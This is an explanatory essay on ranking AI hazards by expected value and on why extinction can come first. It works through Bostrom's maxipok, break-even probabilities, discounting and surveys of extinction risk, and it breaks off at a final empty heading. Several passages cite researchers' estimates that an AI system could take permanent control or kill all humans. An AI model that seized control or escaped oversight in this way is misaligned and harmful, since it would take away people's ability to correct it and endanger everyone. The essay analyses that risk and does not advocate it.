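# How expected value puts extinction first in rankings of AI hazards

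## What does an expected-value ranking of AI hazards compare?

An expected-value ranking of AI hazards lists the ways artificial intelligence could cause harm, ordered by the probability of each harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The same list can include voice-cloning fraud, cyberattacks on hospitals, biased hiring software and loss of human control over a powerful system. Governments, companies and charitable funders make such lists because they cannot work on everything at once, and a common scale lets them compare harms that happen every day with harms that may never happen.

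Human extinction is the most disputed hazard in these rankings. Some researchers on catastrophic risk put it first even when they think it very improbable, reasoning that it would destroy the whole future along with everyone now alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, condensed the idea into a rule of thumb, maxipok, under which people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. This raises the worry that a speculative harm will crowd out harms that are certain. How far the worry is justified depends on a few assumptions about value and probability, which are easier to identify once the arithmetic is written out.

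### From a hazard to a number

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The EU's AI Act defines risk the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*). Bostrom divides the size of a harm into scope (how many people it would affect, including people not yet born) and severity (how badly it would affect them). He also points out that nobody can judge how serious a risk is before choosing a standard for how bad each outcome would be. So a ranking of hazards includes an ethical judgement, even when it looks like a table of measurements.

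In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives this limit as an example of how safety-critical industries weigh severity and likelihood together. Loss of control over AI has no history comparable to aviation's long record of flights, so a probability for it can only be a degree of belief. Bostrom describes the relevant sense of probability as the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available.

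The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Petra Kosonen illustrates this with two charities in *Tiny probabilities of great value*. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. B's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so expected-value reasoning favours B, even though a donor who picks it has a 99% chance of saving no one. Expected loss is the same calculation with harms in place of benefits.

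The hazards can then be ranked simply by multiplying each one's likelihood by its impact and sorting the results. The international risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends roughly this, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Under the standard, organisations should rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

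### A worked example

The hazards below are invented, and their figures are not forecasts. The unit of loss is the life-equivalent, a harm as bad as the loss of one human life, so that ruined savings and deaths can be compared. All the figures cover the same period.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss if it happens (life-equivalents) | Expected loss (life-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: fraud by means of AI | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
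| C: a cyberattack by means of AI | 0.05 | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
| X: human extinction caused by AI | $p$ | $L$ | $p \times L$ |

Hazard F is a certain harm, meaning one that is already happening or is sure to happen. It ranks above C, although the cyberattack would be ten times as bad if it happened. C's expected loss is 500,000 lives, but no possible outcome has that death toll. There is a 5% chance that 10 million people die and a 95% chance that nobody does. An expected-value ranking counts that gamble as exactly as bad as the certain loss of 500,000 lives.

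Expressing fraud in life-equivalents requires an exchange rate, and people disagree about what it should be or whether one exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises this difficulty for AI, where economic losses, physical injuries, rights violations and a slow erosion of trust may seem to have no common measure. This is a serious objection to the whole method, but it applies to comparing F with C just as much as to any comparison involving extinction.

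In the row for X, $L$ stands for the loss from extinction. Its size is in dispute, since it may or may not include the lives that people would have gone on to live in later centuries, and the reasoning works without fixing it. X and F have the same expected loss when

$$p \times L = 1{,}000{,}000$$

Dividing both sides by $L$ gives the break-even probability, here called $b$:

$$b = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{L}$$

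The break-even probability $b$ is the certain loss divided by the loss from extinction. If $p$ is higher than $b$, the order is X, F, C. C's expected loss is half of F's, so the order is F, X, C when $p$ is between $b/2$ and $b$, and F, C, X when $p$ is below $b/2$.

If $L$ is a thousand times larger, X needs only a thousandth of the probability to outrank F. Probability cannot exceed 1, but the formula sets no limit on $L$, so a large enough $L$ will push the break-even point below any forecaster's estimate of $p$ that is above zero. This asymmetry gives the argument for ranking extinction first its force.

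All of this needs actual numbers. Many organisations use a risk matrix instead, a grid with classes of likelihood along one side and classes of severity along the other. The risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, less than 10% for example, and that they can give identical ratings to risks of very different size. It is easy to reproduce the problem with F, C and X. Suppose the top class of severity begins at one million lives. All the hazards in the table fall into that class, only likelihood separates them, and X comes last whenever $p$ is below 5%, however large $L$ may be. (Surveys of AI experts have used severity scales with a top class of this sort.)

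### The largest hazard and the next unit of effort

Expected loss measures how bad a hazard is, but a funder wants to know how much expected loss the next unit of effort would remove. Rankings often conflate the two. The ISO 31000 advice to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm does so openly, since that policy is right only if effort does the most good where the harm is largest.

James Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, distinguishes the size of a risk from how much additional spending would reduce it. He discusses the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff had ranked environmental threats by size to guide the agency's spending. He draws three hypothetical risks as curves that fall as spending on them increases. The smallest risk has the steepest curve, so it should get the next small sum. The largest risk is the second priority, and the middle one is the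 last.

The running example behaves in the same way once it includes actions. Suppose, again by invention, that one more team of specialists could either prevent 2% of the fraud or lower the chance of the cyberattack from 5% to 4%. Work on fraud would save 20,000 life-equivalents. Work on the cyberattack would save 1% of 10 million, or 100,000, so the team should go to C even though F is the larger hazard. For extinction, what matters is the amount by which the team could lower $p$. Call that amount $d$. The work is then worth $d \times L$, and it beats work on the cyberattack if

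$$d > \frac{100{,}000}{L}$$

The comparison depends on the probability of extinction, $p$, only in that $d$ cannot be larger than $p$. Even a good estimate of $p$ therefore gives only an upper limit on $d$. Someone who thinks extinction fairly likely but sees no way to prevent it should send the team elsewhere. If the risk were easy to reduce, someone who thinks extinction unlikely might still have the team work on it. Bostrom's own argument is likewise about the expected value of *reducing* the risk by some small amount.

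Allocating a budget by the size of each risk can achieve much less than allocating it by risk reduction per unit of cost. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) simulated budgets that followed simple formulas such as probability times impact. For a given cost, these formulas achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction of the best possible allocation. An index of risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100%, except at the very smallest budgets. The problems were artificial and their quantities statistically independent, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how much any real agency loses, but Cox had chosen conditions that favoured the simple formulas.

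Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, finds that even a ranking of actions can go wrong. When the actions' benefits are uncertain and correlated, working down the list until the money runs out no longer gives the greatest benefit. For instance, two safety projects that rely on the same untested technique may well fail together, and a list that scores each project separately does not account for this.

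Data on AI seldom show which hazards are easiest to reduce. Saeri and colleagues came fairly close by having experts judge each risk twice, once assuming that organisations carry on as they are and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. With those efforts, the experts' estimate for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities (a category much wider than extinction) fell by ten percentage points, to 12%. The drop may mean that the experts thought this danger responds well to effort, that effort was already under way, or just that a high estimate has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

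Ranking hazards does require far less information, and Hammitt accepts it as a shortcut where the larger risks are also the ones that spending reduces most efficiently. His other objection is harder to answer. A hazard's rank depends on how finely the analyst divides the list, and there is no correct way to divide it. If the analyst splits F into four kinds of fraud that each cause a loss of 250,000 life-equivalents, C, at 500,000, moves above all of them even though the hazards themselves are unchanged. Categories in real lists also overlap. The list that Saeri and colleagues used has one entry for weapons and cyberattacks and another for dangerous capabilities, and an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could plausibly go under either.

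The problem is worse for X, because extinction is an outcome, whereas fraud and cyberattacks are causes. An analyst could delete the row for X and divide its probability among the hazards that might lead to extinction. With a large enough $L$, the hazard that received the largest share would then rank first, and it might be labeled "cyberattack". So a dispute over whether "extinction" belongs first can be partly a dispute about labels.

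### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Hazard X is human extinction, meaning that no human beings remain. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An AI system would cause extinction if it designed a virus that killed every person. If a government used AI to set up a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove, that would be an existential catastrophe with billions of people still alive. The *Existential risk* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, gives extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as its examples.

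Using an estimate of existential risk as $p$ tends to rank X too high, because existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction and is therefore at least as probable. It is also uncertain what counts as an existential catastrophe. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so if machines killed every human and then built their own civilisation, it is debatable whether humanity in his sense would have gone extinct. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers it not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and discusses whether to define it by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value.

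### The assumptions behind the order

Three assumptions largely determine where X goes. The most influential is about the value of the future that would be lost if humanity went extinct. Counting everyone who might ever live, instead of only people now alive, can raise $L$ by many orders of magnitude and lower the break-even probability by the same factor.

Another assumption is that value has no upper limit. Under a bounded utility, which caps the value any outcome can have, $L$ eventually stops growing no matter how many future lives the analyst adds. The remaining assumption is that every probability counts, however small. Some philosophers would set a probability floor, a threshold below which a decision-maker treats a probability as zero. If $p$ is below the floor, the expected loss from X is zero and extinction drops to the bottom of the list, however large $L$ is.

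Kosonen presents limiting value and disregarding very small probabilities as alternatives to fanaticism, the thesis that any probability, however small, can outweigh any certain good if the possible gain is large enough. Fanaticism follows from principles that each look very plausible on their own, so both alternatives require giving up at least one of those principles.

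## Why do some researchers rank extinction above every other harm?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He asked whether the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. The first difference is 99 times as large in deaths, and Parfit expected most people to choose it, but he thought the second was greater. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he points out that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, while the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Survivors of the 99% war might rebuild, whereas killing the last 1% would prevent nearly all the history that people could still have had.

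Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the British public his question, but changed the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step to extinction was the larger one. The share rose to 50% when the question included a reminder of the long-term consequences, and to 77% when it described a very long and happy future. Among people who called existential risk their most important cause, 86% (though only 24 of 28 people) chose the step to extinction without any prompting. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from people not thinking about the long term, but half of those who got the reminder still disagreed with Parfit.

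### The premises

It takes several premises to get from Parfit's judgement to a ranking of hazards. Bostrom's 2013 paper relies on these:

1. Lives usually have positive value, including lives that have not yet begun.
2. Value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
3. The date of a life makes no difference to its value.
4. The future could hold vast numbers of lives.
5. The right way to rank options is by expected value.

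If they all hold, the loss $L$ from hazard X is at least the number of lives the future would otherwise contain, and the break-even probability becomes tiny.

Bostrom first used this reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) to estimate how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly $10^{13}$ stars. With ten billion people around an average star, it could hold $10^{23}$ people, so each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about $10^{29}$ lives per second.

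Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should care about safety rather than speed, even though this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, but nothing people do now is likely to bring settlement forward by more than decades. Suppose a settled supercluster would last a billion years. Raising the chance of settling it by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of that time. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should therefore be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians.

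Later writers often cite the paper for the value lost through extinction, although its title refers to the value lost through delay. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests calling the loss from extinction "astronomical stakes". The term means that the value of the future is many orders of magnitude larger than anything at stake for people alive today.

### How many lives?

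Bostrom's most cautious estimate in 2013 leaves out space travel and digital minds. He assumes that the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can sustain at least a billion people, about an eighth of the present population. That gives $10^9 \times 10^9 = 10^{18}$ years of life, or $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each.

His other estimates cover the part of the universe that humanity could reach. One is $10^{34}$ years of biological human life, assuming that one planet for every thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. The other is $10^{54}$ years of experience for simulated minds, based on his guesses at how much computing power a star could supply and how much a human brain uses. Bostrom admits that some of the inputs are debatable but adds that an error of a few orders of magnitude would hardly affect the conclusion.

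He then asks what a tiny reduction in risk would be worth. One millionth of one percentage point is $10^{-6} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-8}$. With the Earth-only estimate, the gain is

$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}$$

or 100 million lives. Bostrom calls this a lower limit, because the estimate ignores everything beyond the Earth.

He repeats the calculation for simulated minds, with $10^{52}$ lives of ordinary length and only a 1% chance that the estimate is right. He writes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is $10^{20}$. His inputs give $10^{52} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{30}$, so he seems to have understated the result by a factor of ten billion. Even an error that large would not change the argument.

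In the running example, hazard F (fraud) causes a certain loss of a million life-equivalents. With $L = 10^{16}$, the break-even probability is

$$b = \frac{10^{6}}{10^{16}} = 10^{-10}$$

or 1 in 10 billion. Extinction outranks fraud at any probability above that, and the larger estimates push the break-even point down much further:

| Future that extinction would remove | Lives of 100 years | Break-even probability against F |
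|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | $10^{16}$ | 1 in $10^{10}$ |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | $10^{32}$ | 1 in $10^{26}$ |
| Simulated minds across the reachable universe | $10^{52}$ | 1 in $10^{46}$ |

These estimates describe what the future *could* hold, but an expected-value ranking needs the number of lives to expect if humanity avoids a given hazard. That number could be much lower, since humanity might escape one danger and soon die out from another. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, still think it must be enormous, because the largest scenario dominates the average. By their figures, even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds $10^{32}$ lives to the expected total. A sceptic would have to be almost certain that nothing of the kind will happen to justify a much lower average.

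The public's threshold is far above 1 in 10 billion. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30%, while the median estimate of the actual chance was 5%. The 30% isn't strictly comparable with $b$, because respondents were weighing extinction against everything a government does rather than against one fraud problem. Still, the wording seems unlikely to explain a gap of nine orders of magnitude. A 10–15 minute course in expected-value reasoning did not change how participants prioritised extinction, so unfamiliarity with the method probably isn't the main explanation either.

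### What fails without each premise

**Positive value.** If future lives were bad on average, extinction would prevent more suffering than it caused, and $L$ could change sign. Bostrom regards the premise that future lives would be good as one that assumes little, since most people think present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to settle the stars could presumably do at least as well. A critic can also accept that future lives would be good but deny that it is a loss if they never begin, in which case the deaths of people now alive make up most of $L$. Bostrom concedes that on this view, if nobody alive today will live to enjoy the settlement of space, reducing existential risk is very important but no longer dominates everything else.

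The argument for ranking extinction first depends heavily on adding up the value of individual lives. If value grew instead with the number of digits in the count of lives, the Earth's whole future, at $10^{16}$ lives (17 digits), would be worth less than twice as much as the present population of eight billion (10 digits). Few people hold exactly this view, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on addition. Bostrom allows that some goods, such as diversity, may level off as the population grows, provided that some other significant part of value keeps adding up.

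Ranking extinction first assumes that the moral importance of what happens "does not depend on when it happens", as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Many economists disagree and give future welfare less weight because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a billion years of steady population count for about as much as 100 undiscounted years. Bostrom's $10^{16}$ lives then count as $10^{9}$, and the break-even probability rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1,000.

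Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument would fail with even a modest discount rate of this kind. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, as did 38% of the economists in a survey of specialists. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that some discounting would leave his conclusion intact, though he named no rate. The calculation above supports Greaves and MacAskill's concession, at least for a constant rate of 1%.

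Without the premise that vast numbers of people could live in the future, extinction loses its enormous lead but may still come first. If ten billion people at a time live for just another thousand years, that makes $10^{11}$ lives and a break-even probability of 1 in 100,000, which is still well below many estimates of the risk.

Critics gain little by replacing expected value with a risk-averse rule. Greaves and MacAskill think such a rule strengthens their case, because the work they recommend is mostly insurance against disaster. A probability floor, which ignores outcomes below a certain probability, threatens the argument more, and they acknowledge that the argument may depend on their assumption about tiny probabilities.

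Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on this arithmetic. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Bostrom also argues that people who are unsure what is valuable should keep their options open, which extinction would make impossible. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* makes a similar point for a general audience: a civilisation that survives can still solve its other problems. These are good reasons to take extinction seriously, but ranking it a billion times above everything else requires the expected value calculation.

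### Maxipok

Bostrom's rule is "Maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'", and he counts an outcome as OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. The rule ignores all differences among OK outcomes. Someone who followed it strictly would work on fraud only if reducing fraud also made an existential catastrophe less likely. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*.

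Bostrom calls this maxim at best a rule of thumb, "not a principle of absolute validity", because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. He limits it to choices made out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, so it doesn't cover how parents treat their children. His case for it is also conditional. If work on existential safety does many orders of magnitude more expected good than the alternatives, then altruists, who are scarce, should concentrate on it. In a note, he adds that infinite values and extremely small chances remain unsolved problems for theories that add up value in this way.

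Bostrom is bolder elsewhere in the paper. In the policy summary, he suggests that there is a moral case for ranking existential risk reduction strictly above every other global public good. In another note, he comes close to endorsing the crowding-out that critics fear. He worries that alarm about existential risk could serve as an excuse for repression, and he raises the idea of holding the total amount of public concern roughly constant. People would then worry less about smaller risks, such as a terrorist attack that kills a few thousand, as they came to worry more about existential ones.

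Under maxipok, people should act to make extinction less likely. The rule is easy to confuse with maximin, which is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is best, however unlikely that outcome is. Some chance of extinction always remains, so extinction is the worst case for every action. Bostrom says maximin would therefore mean that everyone should start partying, because people would have to choose whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is coming.

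### The price of a life

Bostrom chose his tiny reductions in risk for illustration, while Greaves and MacAskill tried to estimate what real reductions cost. They defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future.

One objection is that the effects of present actions usually fade or become unpredictable within a few generations. Greaves and MacAskill agree that this is often true, but extinction is an exception. Humanity would almost certainly not evolve again, so preventing extinction now could make a difference for as long as humanity then survives. This helps explain why these arguments give extinction more attention than other long-term harms.

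Their benchmark is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000. They compare it with the Spaceguard Survey, NASA's search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, which had cost $71 million by 2012. They assume that an impact by an asteroid at least 10 km across would carry a 1% risk of human extinction, and that advance warning would cut that risk by a twentieth. On these assumptions, the survey lowered the risk of extinction by at least $5 \times 10^{-16}$ for every $100 spent, or about 1 in 3 billion in total.

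The value of that reduction depends on the expected number of future beings. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is $10^{24}$, but they also try $10^{18}$ and $10^{14}$ in case readers find it too speculative. The lowest figure allows for no space settlement and no digital minds. The table converts their results into dollars per life:

| Expected future beings | Spaceguard Survey | Finding the remaining large asteroids | AI safety and policy |
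|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | $0.0000002 | $0.0003 | $0.0000000001 |
| $10^{18}$ | $0.20 | $330 | $0.0001 |
| $10^{14}$ | $2,000 | $3.3 million | $1 |

The survey does more good per dollar than bednets in every row, though only twice as much in the last. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that finding the remaining asteroids would do much less good per dollar, because the survey has already found most of the dangerous ones, and that assuming $10^{14}$ future beings, it would do far less than bednets.

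The comparison also uses "saving a life" in two senses. A bednet saves a child who already exists, while nearly all the lives in the table are those of people who would otherwise never be born. A reader who doesn't think the two kinds of saving are equally valuable has no reason to accept the comparison, even if the asteroid data are good.

### The argument applied to AI

Bostrom's 2013 paper lists machine intelligence among the technologies that may pose significant existential risks. Bostrom feared that new research money would go to "relatively minor risks" that are easy to study within established disciplines, at the expense of subjects such as machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

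Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the stakes even higher. It estimates that humanity could use the matter and energy within its reach to run $10^{58}$ human lives on computers, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book. The post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reproduces the passage in which Bostrom imagines the happiness of each life as a teardrop of joy. Together the tears would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He adds that it is "really important" to make sure they truly are tears of joy.

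Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, which they consider highly conservative. They suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, lowering the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives on their main estimate, or 100 lives on their lowest. They describe the result as "far more than the near-future benefits of bednet distribution". In most of the catastrophes they have in mind, an AI system or a dictator takes permanent control and a large population lives on under that rule, so these are not extinction in the strict sense.

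The AI column in the table looks far better than the asteroid columns, but the evidence behind it is much weaker. Astronomers can count asteroids, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and the 1% is their own estimate. They also give figures under which their argument would fail. If there are $10^{14}$ future beings, the chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, and a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 spent on AI safety saves a thousandth of a life, and bednets do 25 times better. They find this combination unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious.

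## Is the probability of extinction from AI tiny?

Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and some prominent AI researchers now give figures a hundred times higher. The size of the probability matters because critics often compare the case for ranking extinction first to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone's money by promising an enormous reward that almost certainly doesn't exist. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, rejects the comparison because the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". That is true of most published estimates, but their reliability is less clear.

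### What researchers say now

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* refers to AI killing all humans, so this is an estimate of hazard X in the strict sense, over an unusually short period. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that figure "ridiculously high".

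Axios also lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as putting the chance of extinction at 10–20%. Other well-known figures describe different events. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean many things. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November he thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Christiano thinks most people *could* die if humanity loses control, which is a weaker claim than extinction.

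The probability of extinction from AI can be much lower than the probability of AI takeover. Someone who gives takeover a 35% chance and thinks a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction should enter about 9% for $p$.

In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Nobody answered below 5%. A high median is no surprise from people who already work on these risks. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and assigned much of the remaining risk to disempowerment.

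The newest survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers. The typical answer was about 10%. The question covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about this question, so their answers add little independent evidence.

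Individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, at below 0.01%. It warns that "doom" means extinction to some of the people on its list and permanent disempowerment to others.

### What earlier surveys found

The most careful attempt to estimate the risk before the present round of warnings was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organisers recruited specialists in AI and other dangers, along with "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

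Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, confirm that neither side's views moved much in four months of discussion. Forecasters who were best at predicting other participants' views tended to give lower risks, which is slight evidence for the lower figures. The specialists were also an odd sample, since about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction unusually seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

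A median doesn't show how many people think the risk is negligible. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters had given AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. The middle 90% of the nonzero forecasts ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%. All these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT, so they may not reflect what the forecasters think now.

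In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, half the respondents put the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. When the question specified the next 100 years, the mean was 14.4%. The mean was much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the survey's wording may itself encourage respondents to treat AI as an existential threat. Another worry is that unconcerned researchers quit partway through. AI Impacts' *FAQ* calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the least concerned 5% had quit before the end and the least concerned 5% of those remaining had skipped the later extinction question. This calculation doesn't account for researchers who never started the survey.

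The survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a different impression of the field. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, without suggesting extinction or any other answer. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's summary of the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that they are mostly not concerned about it. But a researcher can, without contradiction, give extinction a 5% chance and name misinformation as the greatest worry, so the result is better evidence of what worries researchers than of the size of $p$.

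### The same people, a different form of answer

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same group, the researchers showed respondents examples of improbable events and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million.

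Most respondents probably had no particular number in mind and took one from the form, which would explain the large difference in answers better than a real change of opinion. On a percentage scale, 1% already looks like a way of saying "very unlikely". After reading about lightning strikes and similar events, the same person may express the same vague feeling as one in several million. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them caused the difference.

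This experiment undermines the low answers as much as the high ones, because if the form of the question produced the answer of 5%, it also produced the answer of 1 in 15 million. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the true probability is tiny, though critics of high estimates sometimes cite it as evidence of that.

It is unclear whether the effect extends to experts. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, because most experts had settled views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of 1,000 and the specialists' by 10,000, both groups would end up at about 3 or 4 in a million. The staff member's expectation seems reasonable,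 but it is only a guess, so the tournament's figures are less certain than their two decimal places suggest.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

There is another reason to be suspicious of very low probabilities, and it applies even when careful people have worked them out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe *if the analysis is sound*. The analysis may not be sound. Let $r$ be the probability that the analysis gives, $q$ the chance that the analysis is flawed, and $s$ the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall probability of catastrophe is then

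$$r\,(1 - q) + s\,q$$

The second half of the sum covers the case in which the argument contains a flaw. In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader allows only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed, and only a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. This gives

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 0.000000001 + 0.000001$$

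or just over one in a million. The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail through its background theory, its model of the particular case or its arithmetic. If each has a 99% chance of being sound, the whole argument has a 97% chance.

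Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning behind this figure is mistaken, the total probability can stay below $10^{-40}$ only if the chance of disaster given the mistake is below $10^{-37}$. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of safety if they had got the physics wrong.

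Ord and colleagues acknowledge that extra uncertainty can generally lower a probability as easily as raise it, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. Suppose an argument makes extinction 99.9% likely, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall probability is then about 91%.

The correction barely changes estimates in the middle of the range. Ord and colleagues give the example of a risk that rises from 10% to 10.001%. Their argument therefore neither supports nor weakens Hubinger's figure, and it applies mainly to the forecasters who answered zero. A forecaster who believes that some argument rules out extinction by AI, but allows a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of extinction if it is, should give an estimate of at least 1 in 10,000.

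The weak point is the second number, the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually very hard to estimate. If the reader of the imaginary report had put it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would have been only two in a billion. Anyone free to choose that number could make almost any imagined disaster look worth worrying about, so there has to be some positive reason to think the disaster is possible. There is more reason to think so for loss of control over AI than for an alien invasion, but the formula can't show how much more.

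### Are the numbers worth anything?

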